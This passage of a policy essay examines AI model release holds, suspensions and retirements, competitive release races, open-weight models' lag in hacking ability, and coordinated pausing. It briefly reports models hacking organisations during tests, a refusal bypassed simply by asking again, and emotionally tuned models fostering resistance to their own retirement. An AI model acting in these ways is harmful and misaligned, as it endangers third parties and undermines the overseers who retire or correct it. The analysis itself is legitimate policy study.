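A study of ten volunteers can't show how common any of this is. The volunteers knew in advance that the four days were coming and when they would end, which users in a real suspension usually don't. One participant said she would not have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week, so the study probably missed some of the people a suspension would hurt most.

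In 2023, programmers typically asked a chatbot a question and copied the answer, but many now use tools that change the code directly. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted almost 7.8 million saved changes on GitHub that named Claude as a co-author, from about 185,500 people over 13 months. Anthropic's programming tool adds this label when it makes the change itself. Someone who loses such a tool has to find another that can work in the same project with similar instructions, which is likely to take longer than switching chatbots.

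On the other hand, there are more good models to switch to than in 2023. No one seems to have measured which of these changes matters more. The suspension of Fable 5 is little evidence either way, because the model had been out for only three days and older ones stayed available.

### GPT-4o and Replika

Some users find a fallback model inadequate even when it does the same work. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested under the slogan "Keep4o", and the company restored the old model for paying customers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that in early 2026 OpenAI announced it would end API access to GPT-4o in February.

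Many of the protesters missed the model as they would miss a person. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in 27% of the 1,482 posts it analysed. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a friend and wrote, "I cried all morning."

Other complaints were about work. People had spent a lot of time learning how GPT-4o behaved and building their routines around it, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Switching to a newer model can take these users weeks of adjustment, even if it scores better on every benchmark.

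A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. Slightly more posts were about OpenAI's conduct and trustworthiness than about experiences with GPT-4o. Users also discussed how much notice they had received, how quickly OpenAI retired the model and whether the replacement was ready. OpenAI could have handled all of these better without keeping the model forever.

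Protest posts come from the people who cared most, so the 27% does not mean that a quarter of ChatGPT's users were attached to GPT-4o. Users who preferred GPT-5 or didn't notice the change had no reason to post.

A provider can cause similar distress without switching a model off, as happened with the companion app Replika. Its users talk to an AI character that remembers them, and about half had made theirs a romantic partner. In early 2023 the company removed erotic roleplay for everyone. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) reports that characters that had always gone along with sexual conversation now replied, "let's change the subject". The paper treats the sudden change as a natural experiment and argues that users felt their character had lost its identity, as if it had become a different person.

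According to that research, as reported in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), the share of posts about mental health in Replika's largest online forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the update. This is a fivefold increase, but only about five more posts in every thousand. Some of those posts were very serious, including reports of suicidal thoughts.

The company had good reasons to act. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of users' complaints, found reports of unwanted sexual advances from the chatbot, and of sexual roleplay that continued after a user had said they were a minor. If the age checks worked, removing the feature for minors and making it optional for adults would have dealt with most of this, and adults who had chosen the feature could have kept it. Without reliable age checks, the company could still have warned adults before removing it.

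Attachment also makes it harder to withdraw a model that turns out to be harmful. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The users a suspension would hurt most may therefore include those the model is harming. Providers of companion apps could reduce this problem by telling users from the start that the character will change, and by offering human support when it does.

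### Keeping the old version running

A release hold does little harm to users only if they can keep using the old version. Providers usually plan to retire an old model around the time its successor arrives, so a hold can leave users with neither version if the provider doesn't also postpone the retirement.

Suppose the team in the first example expects the provider to retire its current model on the day the new version comes out, and needs 15 hours each time it switches models. The provider then delays the new version by three weeks. If the provider also postpones the retirement, the team loses six hours, as before. If it doesn't, the team has to switch to the fallback and then switch again when the new version arrives. The team loses three hours a week by using the fallback instead of the new version, plus 15 hours for the extra switch. That total of 24 hours is more than it lost in the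 suspension with a fallback.

Providers could avoid this by retiring a model a fixed time, such as 90 days, after its replacement's general release. Customers could then compare the two on their own work while both are still running.

Some providers already promise notice before they retire a model. By late 2025, Anthropic's developer documentation promised at least 60 days for publicly released models. In November 2025 the company also promised to preserve the weights of its released models for as long as it exists. Anthropic could therefore bring an old model back, but the promise does not give customers a right to use it. OpenAI's early 2026 announcement about GPT-4o gave API users at most two months' notice.

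Sixty days is enough for a team that needs 15 hours to switch, but it may be too short for a hospital that has to validate new software before using it with patients, or for a company whose only engineer on the project has left. A provider could charge such customers extra for a longer period, since running an old model for a few of them takes computers the provider could use for something else.

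A promise of notice doesn't help when a model is suspended in an emergency. Italian users of ChatGPT got no warning in 2023, and neither did Fable 5's customers in 2026. A provider can help more by naming a fallback model that customers can test in advance. The fallback should be different enough from the usual model that the same fault or legal order is unlikely to affect both. A model from the same provider is easier to switch to, but one from another provider, or an open-weight model run on the customer's own computers, protects better against an order aimed at one company.

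Old versions shouldn't always stay available. They may have weaker safeguards than their successors, and a provider that finds a serious fault in one should withdraw it even if the replacement isn't ready. But when a new version is delayed for a reason that applies only to it, retiring the old one on schedule adds to the disruption for users without making anyone safer.

### People who never had the new version

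People harmed by a suspension are easy to find because they complain and researchers can measure what they stopped doing. Delays can seem less harmful than they are because people who would have benefited from an earlier release often don't know it.

A small loss for many people can add up to more than a large loss for a few. If 100,000 teams each lose six hours to a delay, the total is 600,000 hours. A suspension in which 20,000 teams each lose 18 hours would cause far more protest, even though the total is smaller, at 360,000 hours.

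The average can also hide large individual losses. A new version that saves teams two hours a week on average might save nine out of ten teams nothing and the tenth 20 hours, because it is the first version that can do that team's work. Mythos Preview put Mozilla's security team in a similar position to the tenth team. If Anthropic had withheld the model from Mozilla too, few people outside the two organisations would have known what Firefox's users were missing.

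A delayed release postpones some benefits and permanently removes others. A company that gets a better model three weeks late can write the same report three weeks later, but it can't undo a missed deadline. Nor can a later release help a patient whose illness the better model would have helped a doctor recognise in time. A customer's delay may also differ in length from the hold. A bank that updates its software once a quarter could lose no time from a three-week hold, or lose three months if the hold makes it miss an update.

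The losses add up if a provider delays every version. With two new versions a year, each delayed by three weeks, the team in the example loses 12 hours a year. Its average yearly loss would be the same if it instead lost 18 hours to a suspension once every 18 months.

The Italian studies can't be used to measure what users lose when a new version is delayed, because they compare having ChatGPT with not having it. The value of a new version over the old one is usually smaller. GovAI's data on late releases in Europe doesn't measure that value either, but researchers could use the release dates as the Italian studies used the block, by comparing European and American programmers during the weeks when only the Americans had a new model.

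A provider could measure the difference more directly during a staged release. If more customers qualify for early access than it can admit, it could choose among them by lottery and compare what the admitted and waiting customers get done. This would let it estimate what the waiting customers lose with each further week of delay.

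## Rivals, substitutes and the incentive to release early

A developer that delays a model may lose money because its customers can buy a similar one from a competitor. If the competitor's model is just as dangerous, the delay shifts sales to the competitor without making anyone safer. Developers therefore have a reason to release earlier than they would like.

Customers and attackers may not find a substitute at the same time. A customer only needs a rival's hosted model, while many attackers need a model without working safeguards. In 2026 the two sometimes became available several months apart.

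### A race between two companies

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models the pressure to release early as a game between two companies. The paper is an unreviewed preprint from March, marked incomplete, and parts of it are wrong, but it explains well why companies hurry.

Both companies start work at the same time, and their models improve quickly at first and then more slowly. In Qi's main example, quality after time t is 1 − e^(−t), so it starts at zero and approaches 1. The company that releases first gets a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets the rest. Money earned later is worth less, at a discount rate of 0.1. A company's profit is therefore

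e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) × its market share

A company with no rival waits to release its model until the model's improvement slows to 10% per unit of time, because after that the improvement no longer makes up for the delay. This happens at t = ln 11, or about 2.40 in arbitrary units of time, when quality is 0.91.

Now suppose there are two companies and the first to release gets 60% of the market. These are the profits for some of the possible dates:

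| What the companies do | Profit of the first to release | Profit of the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both release at 2.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| One releases just before 2.40, the other at 2.40 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| One releases at 0.72, the other at 2.40 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Both release at 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Both companies would do well if they waited until 2.40, but either could then earn more by releasing a moment earlier. Its rival would expect this and plan to release slightly earlier still. The planned date keeps getting earlier until it reaches 0.72, when quality is only 0.51 and being first earns no more than letting the other company go first and following at 2.40.

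A bigger advantage for the first company makes the race worse. If the first company gets 70% of the market, the date moves to 0.38. Adding competitors has the same effect. With three companies, if the first still gets 60% and the others get 20% each, the date would be about 0.28. Qi concludes that breaking up a concentrated AI industry could make releases less safe, which puts competition policy and safety policy in conflict.

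Qi also says that both companies release at 0.72, but this contradicts the paper's own assumptions. If they did, each would earn 0.24, but either could earn 0.29 by waiting until 2.40. A more consistent result is that one company releases early and the other waits. The race then rushes only one of the two models, although it is the one most customers use.

This also weakens Qi's best real-world evidence, that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released leading models within a couple of weeks in November 2025. The corrected game predicts a gap between releases. Releases could also cluster for other reasons, such as companies getting new chips at about the same time.

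### Fixed waits and minimum standards

Qi claims that a mandatory waiting period makes models worse. Suppose a regulator requires companies to submit a finished model and then wait 0.3 units of time before releasing it, without changing it in the meantime. According to Qi, the companies still race to release at time 0.72, so they have to submit at 0.42. The public gets the model no later than it would have without the rule, but its quality is 0.34 instead of the 0.51 it would have reached by 0.72.

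A minimum standard doesn't have this problem, because a company can't meet it by submitting early. In the same example, Qi assumes that a model does harm equal to (1 − q)², where q is its quality. The best release date for society is then 2.64, when quality is 0.93. If the regulator forbids the release of any model below that quality, neither company can gain by hurrying.

The argument for standards is sound within the game, but the argument against fixed waits contains a mistake. Both companies have to wait 0.3, so the wait lowers the profit from leading and the profit from following by the same proportion and doesn't change the date at which the two profits are equal. Qi's appendix shows this but then subtracts 0.3 from the date anyway. Without that step, the companies submit at 0.72 as before and release at 1.02, and quality stays at 0.51.

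Qi adds that a wait would improve quality if companies could keep working on the model during it. But in the game, they could then submit an unfinished model at 0.42, keep improving it and release it at 0.72, just as they would without the rule. A regulator that allows changes during a review therefore has to specify what must be ready when the review starts.

A waiting period might still cause a rush if it applied to only one company. Suppose a foreign rival without a waiting period plans to release at 0.72. To match this date, a company subject to the wait would have to submit its model at 0.42, with quality at 0.34. It would earn about 0.19 even if it got the 60% that goes to the first company, compared with 0.28 if it finished its model properly and came second. With these numbers it shouldn't rush, but executives who overestimate the advantage of being first might rush anyway.

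The claim that a fixed wait lowers quality is therefore not a good reason to oppose one. A better objection is that a fixed wait may achieve nothing on its own. In Qi's game, nobody tests the model or repairs software during the wait, so the public gets the same model later.

Qi acknowledges that standards have problems too. The EU has had trouble writing technical standards for its AI Act, and a standard that nobody can define precisely may delay releases for an unknown time. Companies can also release a model first in countries without the standard.

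### When a better model is more dangerous

In Qi's game, a better model always does less harm. This assumption is reasonable for faults such as false answers, which further work tends to reduce, but not for dual-use abilities such as hacking. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Further development of such a model increases the danger unless its safeguards improve at least as fast as its abilities. A minimum standard should therefore measure the safeguards and the model's behaviour, since a standard for general quality could reward companies for building a more dangerous model.

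In the game, a model also never changes after release, and the first company keeps its advantage forever. In practice, providers often update hosted models, and customers switch providers. Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months while OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and still became one of the world's most valuable companies. Being first may matter less than executives fear, though one company's success isn't enough evidence to be sure.

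In a second economic model, presented in *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can make companies release too late as well as too early. The advantage of being first encourages a race, which becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more similar. But a company can also wait and learn from what goes wrong with its rival's release. If every company hopes to do this, too few of them release anything.

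### Whether rivals waited in 2026

Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models after it announced on April 7, 2026, that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's Muse Spark as released on April 8 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 on April 20. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23.

GPT-5.5 is the most important of these because it was also very good at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that it and Mythos Preview brought two of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to ordinary customers, with safeguards. OpenAI must have been close to finishing the model when Anthropic made its announcement, so the release was probably not a reaction to that announcement. But OpenAI evidently didn't see Anthropic's decision as a reason to wait.

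Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public on April 16, so its own customers also got a new model during the hold. A developer can limit its losses this way if it has a less dangerous model ready.

The same thing happened in August, while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6 Astra. The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its weights on August 28, six days before OpenAI began its limited rollout. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos in the weeks after it became public that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's own pause in general release, disclosed on November 30, is too recent to judge.

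Rivals did copy the methods of staged release, though. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected partners early access. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.ai's unusual explanation that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more safeguards. In The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, said he believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai's announcement echoed the language of Project Glasswing, although the company also criticised the idea that a few closed providers should control such tools.

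One developer's hold can therefore influence how others release their models, even if it doesn't affect when they release them. Copying that approach is less useful for open weights, since users can remove the safeguards. Z.ai's two-week hold gave its partners a short head start but probably did little to protect against determined misuse after August 28.

### How far behind open-weight models are

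OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5, so it could still block misuse and close accounts. Attackers who want to avoid such controls can wait for an open-weight model that is good enough. The open-weight lag, which is the time between a leading closed model and an open-weight model of similar ability, is therefore a rough guide to how long a hold can keep a capability from these attackers.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
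| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

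The average lag of four months in early 2026 equals 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in the skill that makes a model dangerous may be longer or shorter than this average over many subjects.

The benchmarks behind the index may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap might then be seven or eight months. But the private tests could exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models on third-party servers, where they may perform worse.

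AISI tested hacking directly by giving models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. In one 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind.

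The simulated networks had no defenders to notice an attack and respond, so the results don't show whether either model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't try to get the best performance out of them. AISI tested only hacking, so the lag could be quite different for biology.

Cost matters too, because an attacker with a cheap model can try more often. At advertised prices, one long attack cost AISI's testers about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but asking again usually worked.

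All these estimates compare a new open model with an older closed one, but a developer deciding on a hold needs to know how long others will take to match its new model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the difference. On one index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The 3.4-month gap is little help in predicting when an open model would reach 60. CAISI (the earlier name of the US Commerce Department's testing centre) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

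AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate how soon open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days after Anthropic announced that it was restricting Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched that model in at least one respect. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic had models write complete exploits for flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

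On a broader set of hacking tests, Epoch AI places GLM-5.3 level with closed models that were six to seven months older, which would predate the announcement of Mythos Preview. The 143 days therefore measure how long a substitute took to appear for one important task, and substitutes for others may take longer. Z.ai's own results also suggest this. GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but completed 130 exploit-writing tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

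*The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that attackers keep the old model until the early-access window closes. A 12-week window for Mythos Preview would have closed well before GLM-5.3 arrived, but the 24-week window that the paper reports for two flaws would have closed 25 days afterwards.

Most of the holds in 2026 were much shorter than the time open models take to catch up. OpenAI delayed Astra for 27 days. A hold of that length probably keeps a new capability from attackers who rely on open models, unless a rival releases a hosted model with weak safeguards in the meantime. But customers could have switched from Anthropic to GPT-5.5 after 16 days. A developer can therefore lose customers during a long hold and still reduce misuse, as long as its rivals' safeguards work.

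### Time for society to adapt

If open models catch up within months, no developer can keep a dangerous capability from attackers for good, but a developer can still give people time to prepare. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes it as the period between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the technology from spreading.

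*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why leading developers have a period before others catch up. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model of a given quality, so more groups can afford one each year. The same improvements let the biggest spenders build even better models, so they usually discover a dangerous capability first. How much protection society can build depends on how long others take to reach the same capability.

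Training a program to recognise the contents of pictures with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year, so a group with a tenth of a leader's budget could match the leader's result about 21 months later.

Rivals seem to match leading language models quickly. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error. Later developers can use methods that others have shown to work, and they can sometimes train on answers from the leader's model.

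Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also expect access to become harder to control as the number of developers grows, and point out that restricting it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They propose reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a similar case by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty and decades of diplomacy, and has been possible partly because every bomb needs scarce nuclear material.

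One objection is that a few months is too short. In the first seven weeks of Project Glasswing, maintainers patched only a small share of the serious flaws Anthropic reported to them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open weights, who says attackers can change tactics in a week while a hospital can't.

Defenders can help attackers by accident. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes' code was already public, but users had not yet received the update. Organisations that find more flaws during the buffer, and publish more fixes, give attackers more of these opportunities. They can reduce the danger by shipping the update as soon as the code becomes public.

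Uren argued in June, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that debating access to Mythos had little point when open models were improving so fast. He thought the security agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agreed, because they had just called on organisations to strengthen their defences. But a five-month restriction can still be useful. Mozilla, for example, shipped its Firefox fixes long before GLM-5.3 appeared.

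The buffer is most valuable for organisations that have early access and can update their software quickly. Hospitals and small companies may hardly use it, so governments that rely on adaptation would have to pay for more people to repair and update systems. The argument for a buffer is weaker in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may have such a large advantage there that giving defenders better models wouldn't help. They think governments should prepare ways to restrict the spread of such capabilities early.

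### Anthropic's revised pledge

A developer that expects its rivals to keep going may decide that a promise to wait is pointless. Anthropic decided this in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Qi recounts that the company dropped this commitment and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival developers continued. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

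Kaplan's argument is strongest for misuse by customers. If two companies sell equally capable models with equally good safeguards, withdrawing one model mostly sends its users to the other. The argument is weaker if the rival's model is a little less capable or has better safeguards. It hardly applies to accidents inside a company. Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during its tests, and pausing those tests would have prevented the hacks regardless of what OpenAI was doing.

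Qi treats the change as confirmation that competition destroys voluntary promises. Yet Anthropic voluntarily restricted Mythos Preview less than two months later, and paused general release in the autumn. It seems to have had a lead with Mythos Preview, so it had less to lose by waiting.

Competitors can't rely on a company's decision to wait if the company can change its mind. In Qi's game, a promise makes rivals wait only if they can see whether the company is keeping it and know that breaking it will be costly. When both are true, the two companies can agree to release at 2.40 and earn 0.36 each, more than either earns by racing. Anthropic's old pledge depended only on its own safety measures. A promise to wait as long as named competitors also wait would address Kaplan's objection, if someone could check it.

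### Pausing together and competition law

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers learn of the result and pause similar work. They all then study the capability and resume only after putting adequate safeguards in place.

The scheme could take four forms. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement with one another. They could all hire the same auditor, who would tell them when to stop. Or a law could require them to pause.

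If developers pause releases together, they have much less reason to race, because no participant loses customers to another. But agreeing to pause could be illegal, because competition law in the US and the EU restricts agreements between competitors that limit what customers can buy, and delaying new products limits it. The leading developers might also abuse a joint pause of, say, six months to keep selling their existing models without paying to improve them.

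A legal requirement is the safest option for the companies, because they would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. With a shared auditor, they wouldn't have to show each other their plans, but a court might still regard the arrangement as an agreement. An agreement on a common safety test would probably be easier to defend than one on a release date, because the companies would still compete to pass the test first. The test would also work much like the minimum standard in Qi's game.

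Regulators could tell companies in advance which kinds of cooperation they consider acceptable. This seems difficult in the US at the moment, since the Federal Trade Commission has warned about companies that use safety to keep competitors out.

A pause would also have to include enough developers. An agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot, so it could keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for perhaps only half a year, based on current estimates of how far Chinese developers lag behind. Z.ai's two-week hold suggests that Chinese developers may be willing to discuss common rules, but the company acted for its own reasons and made no commitment to anyone else.

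### Calls to slow the whole industry

In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Dario Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step and that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also expressed support.

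None of these promises made anyone slow down, since a company can have evaluators in its offices and keep working at full speed. But the evaluators would make a later agreement easier to enforce because they could notice if a company broke it. OpenAI's plan to publish changes in its models' perplexity would also help competitors see whether the company had slowed down.

Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. If every company can judge its own models and stop when it should, companies don't need to coordinate. This is a fair point about faults that a developer can find and fix by itself, but it doesn't address the problem in Qi's game, in which each company would like to wait but releases early because it expects the other to do so.

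A more serious criticism is that slowing down would let others catch up. Suppose US developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones and cut their pace in half while the Chinese continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. In reality the lead might last longer, because developers that copy the leaders would have less to copy.

The US companies' lead therefore limits how long they can slow down on their own. A few months would be enough to secure their test environments or improve a classifier. Problems that could take years, such as reliably predicting how a model will behave outside its tests, would probably require a longer slowdown that the Chinese developers also joined.
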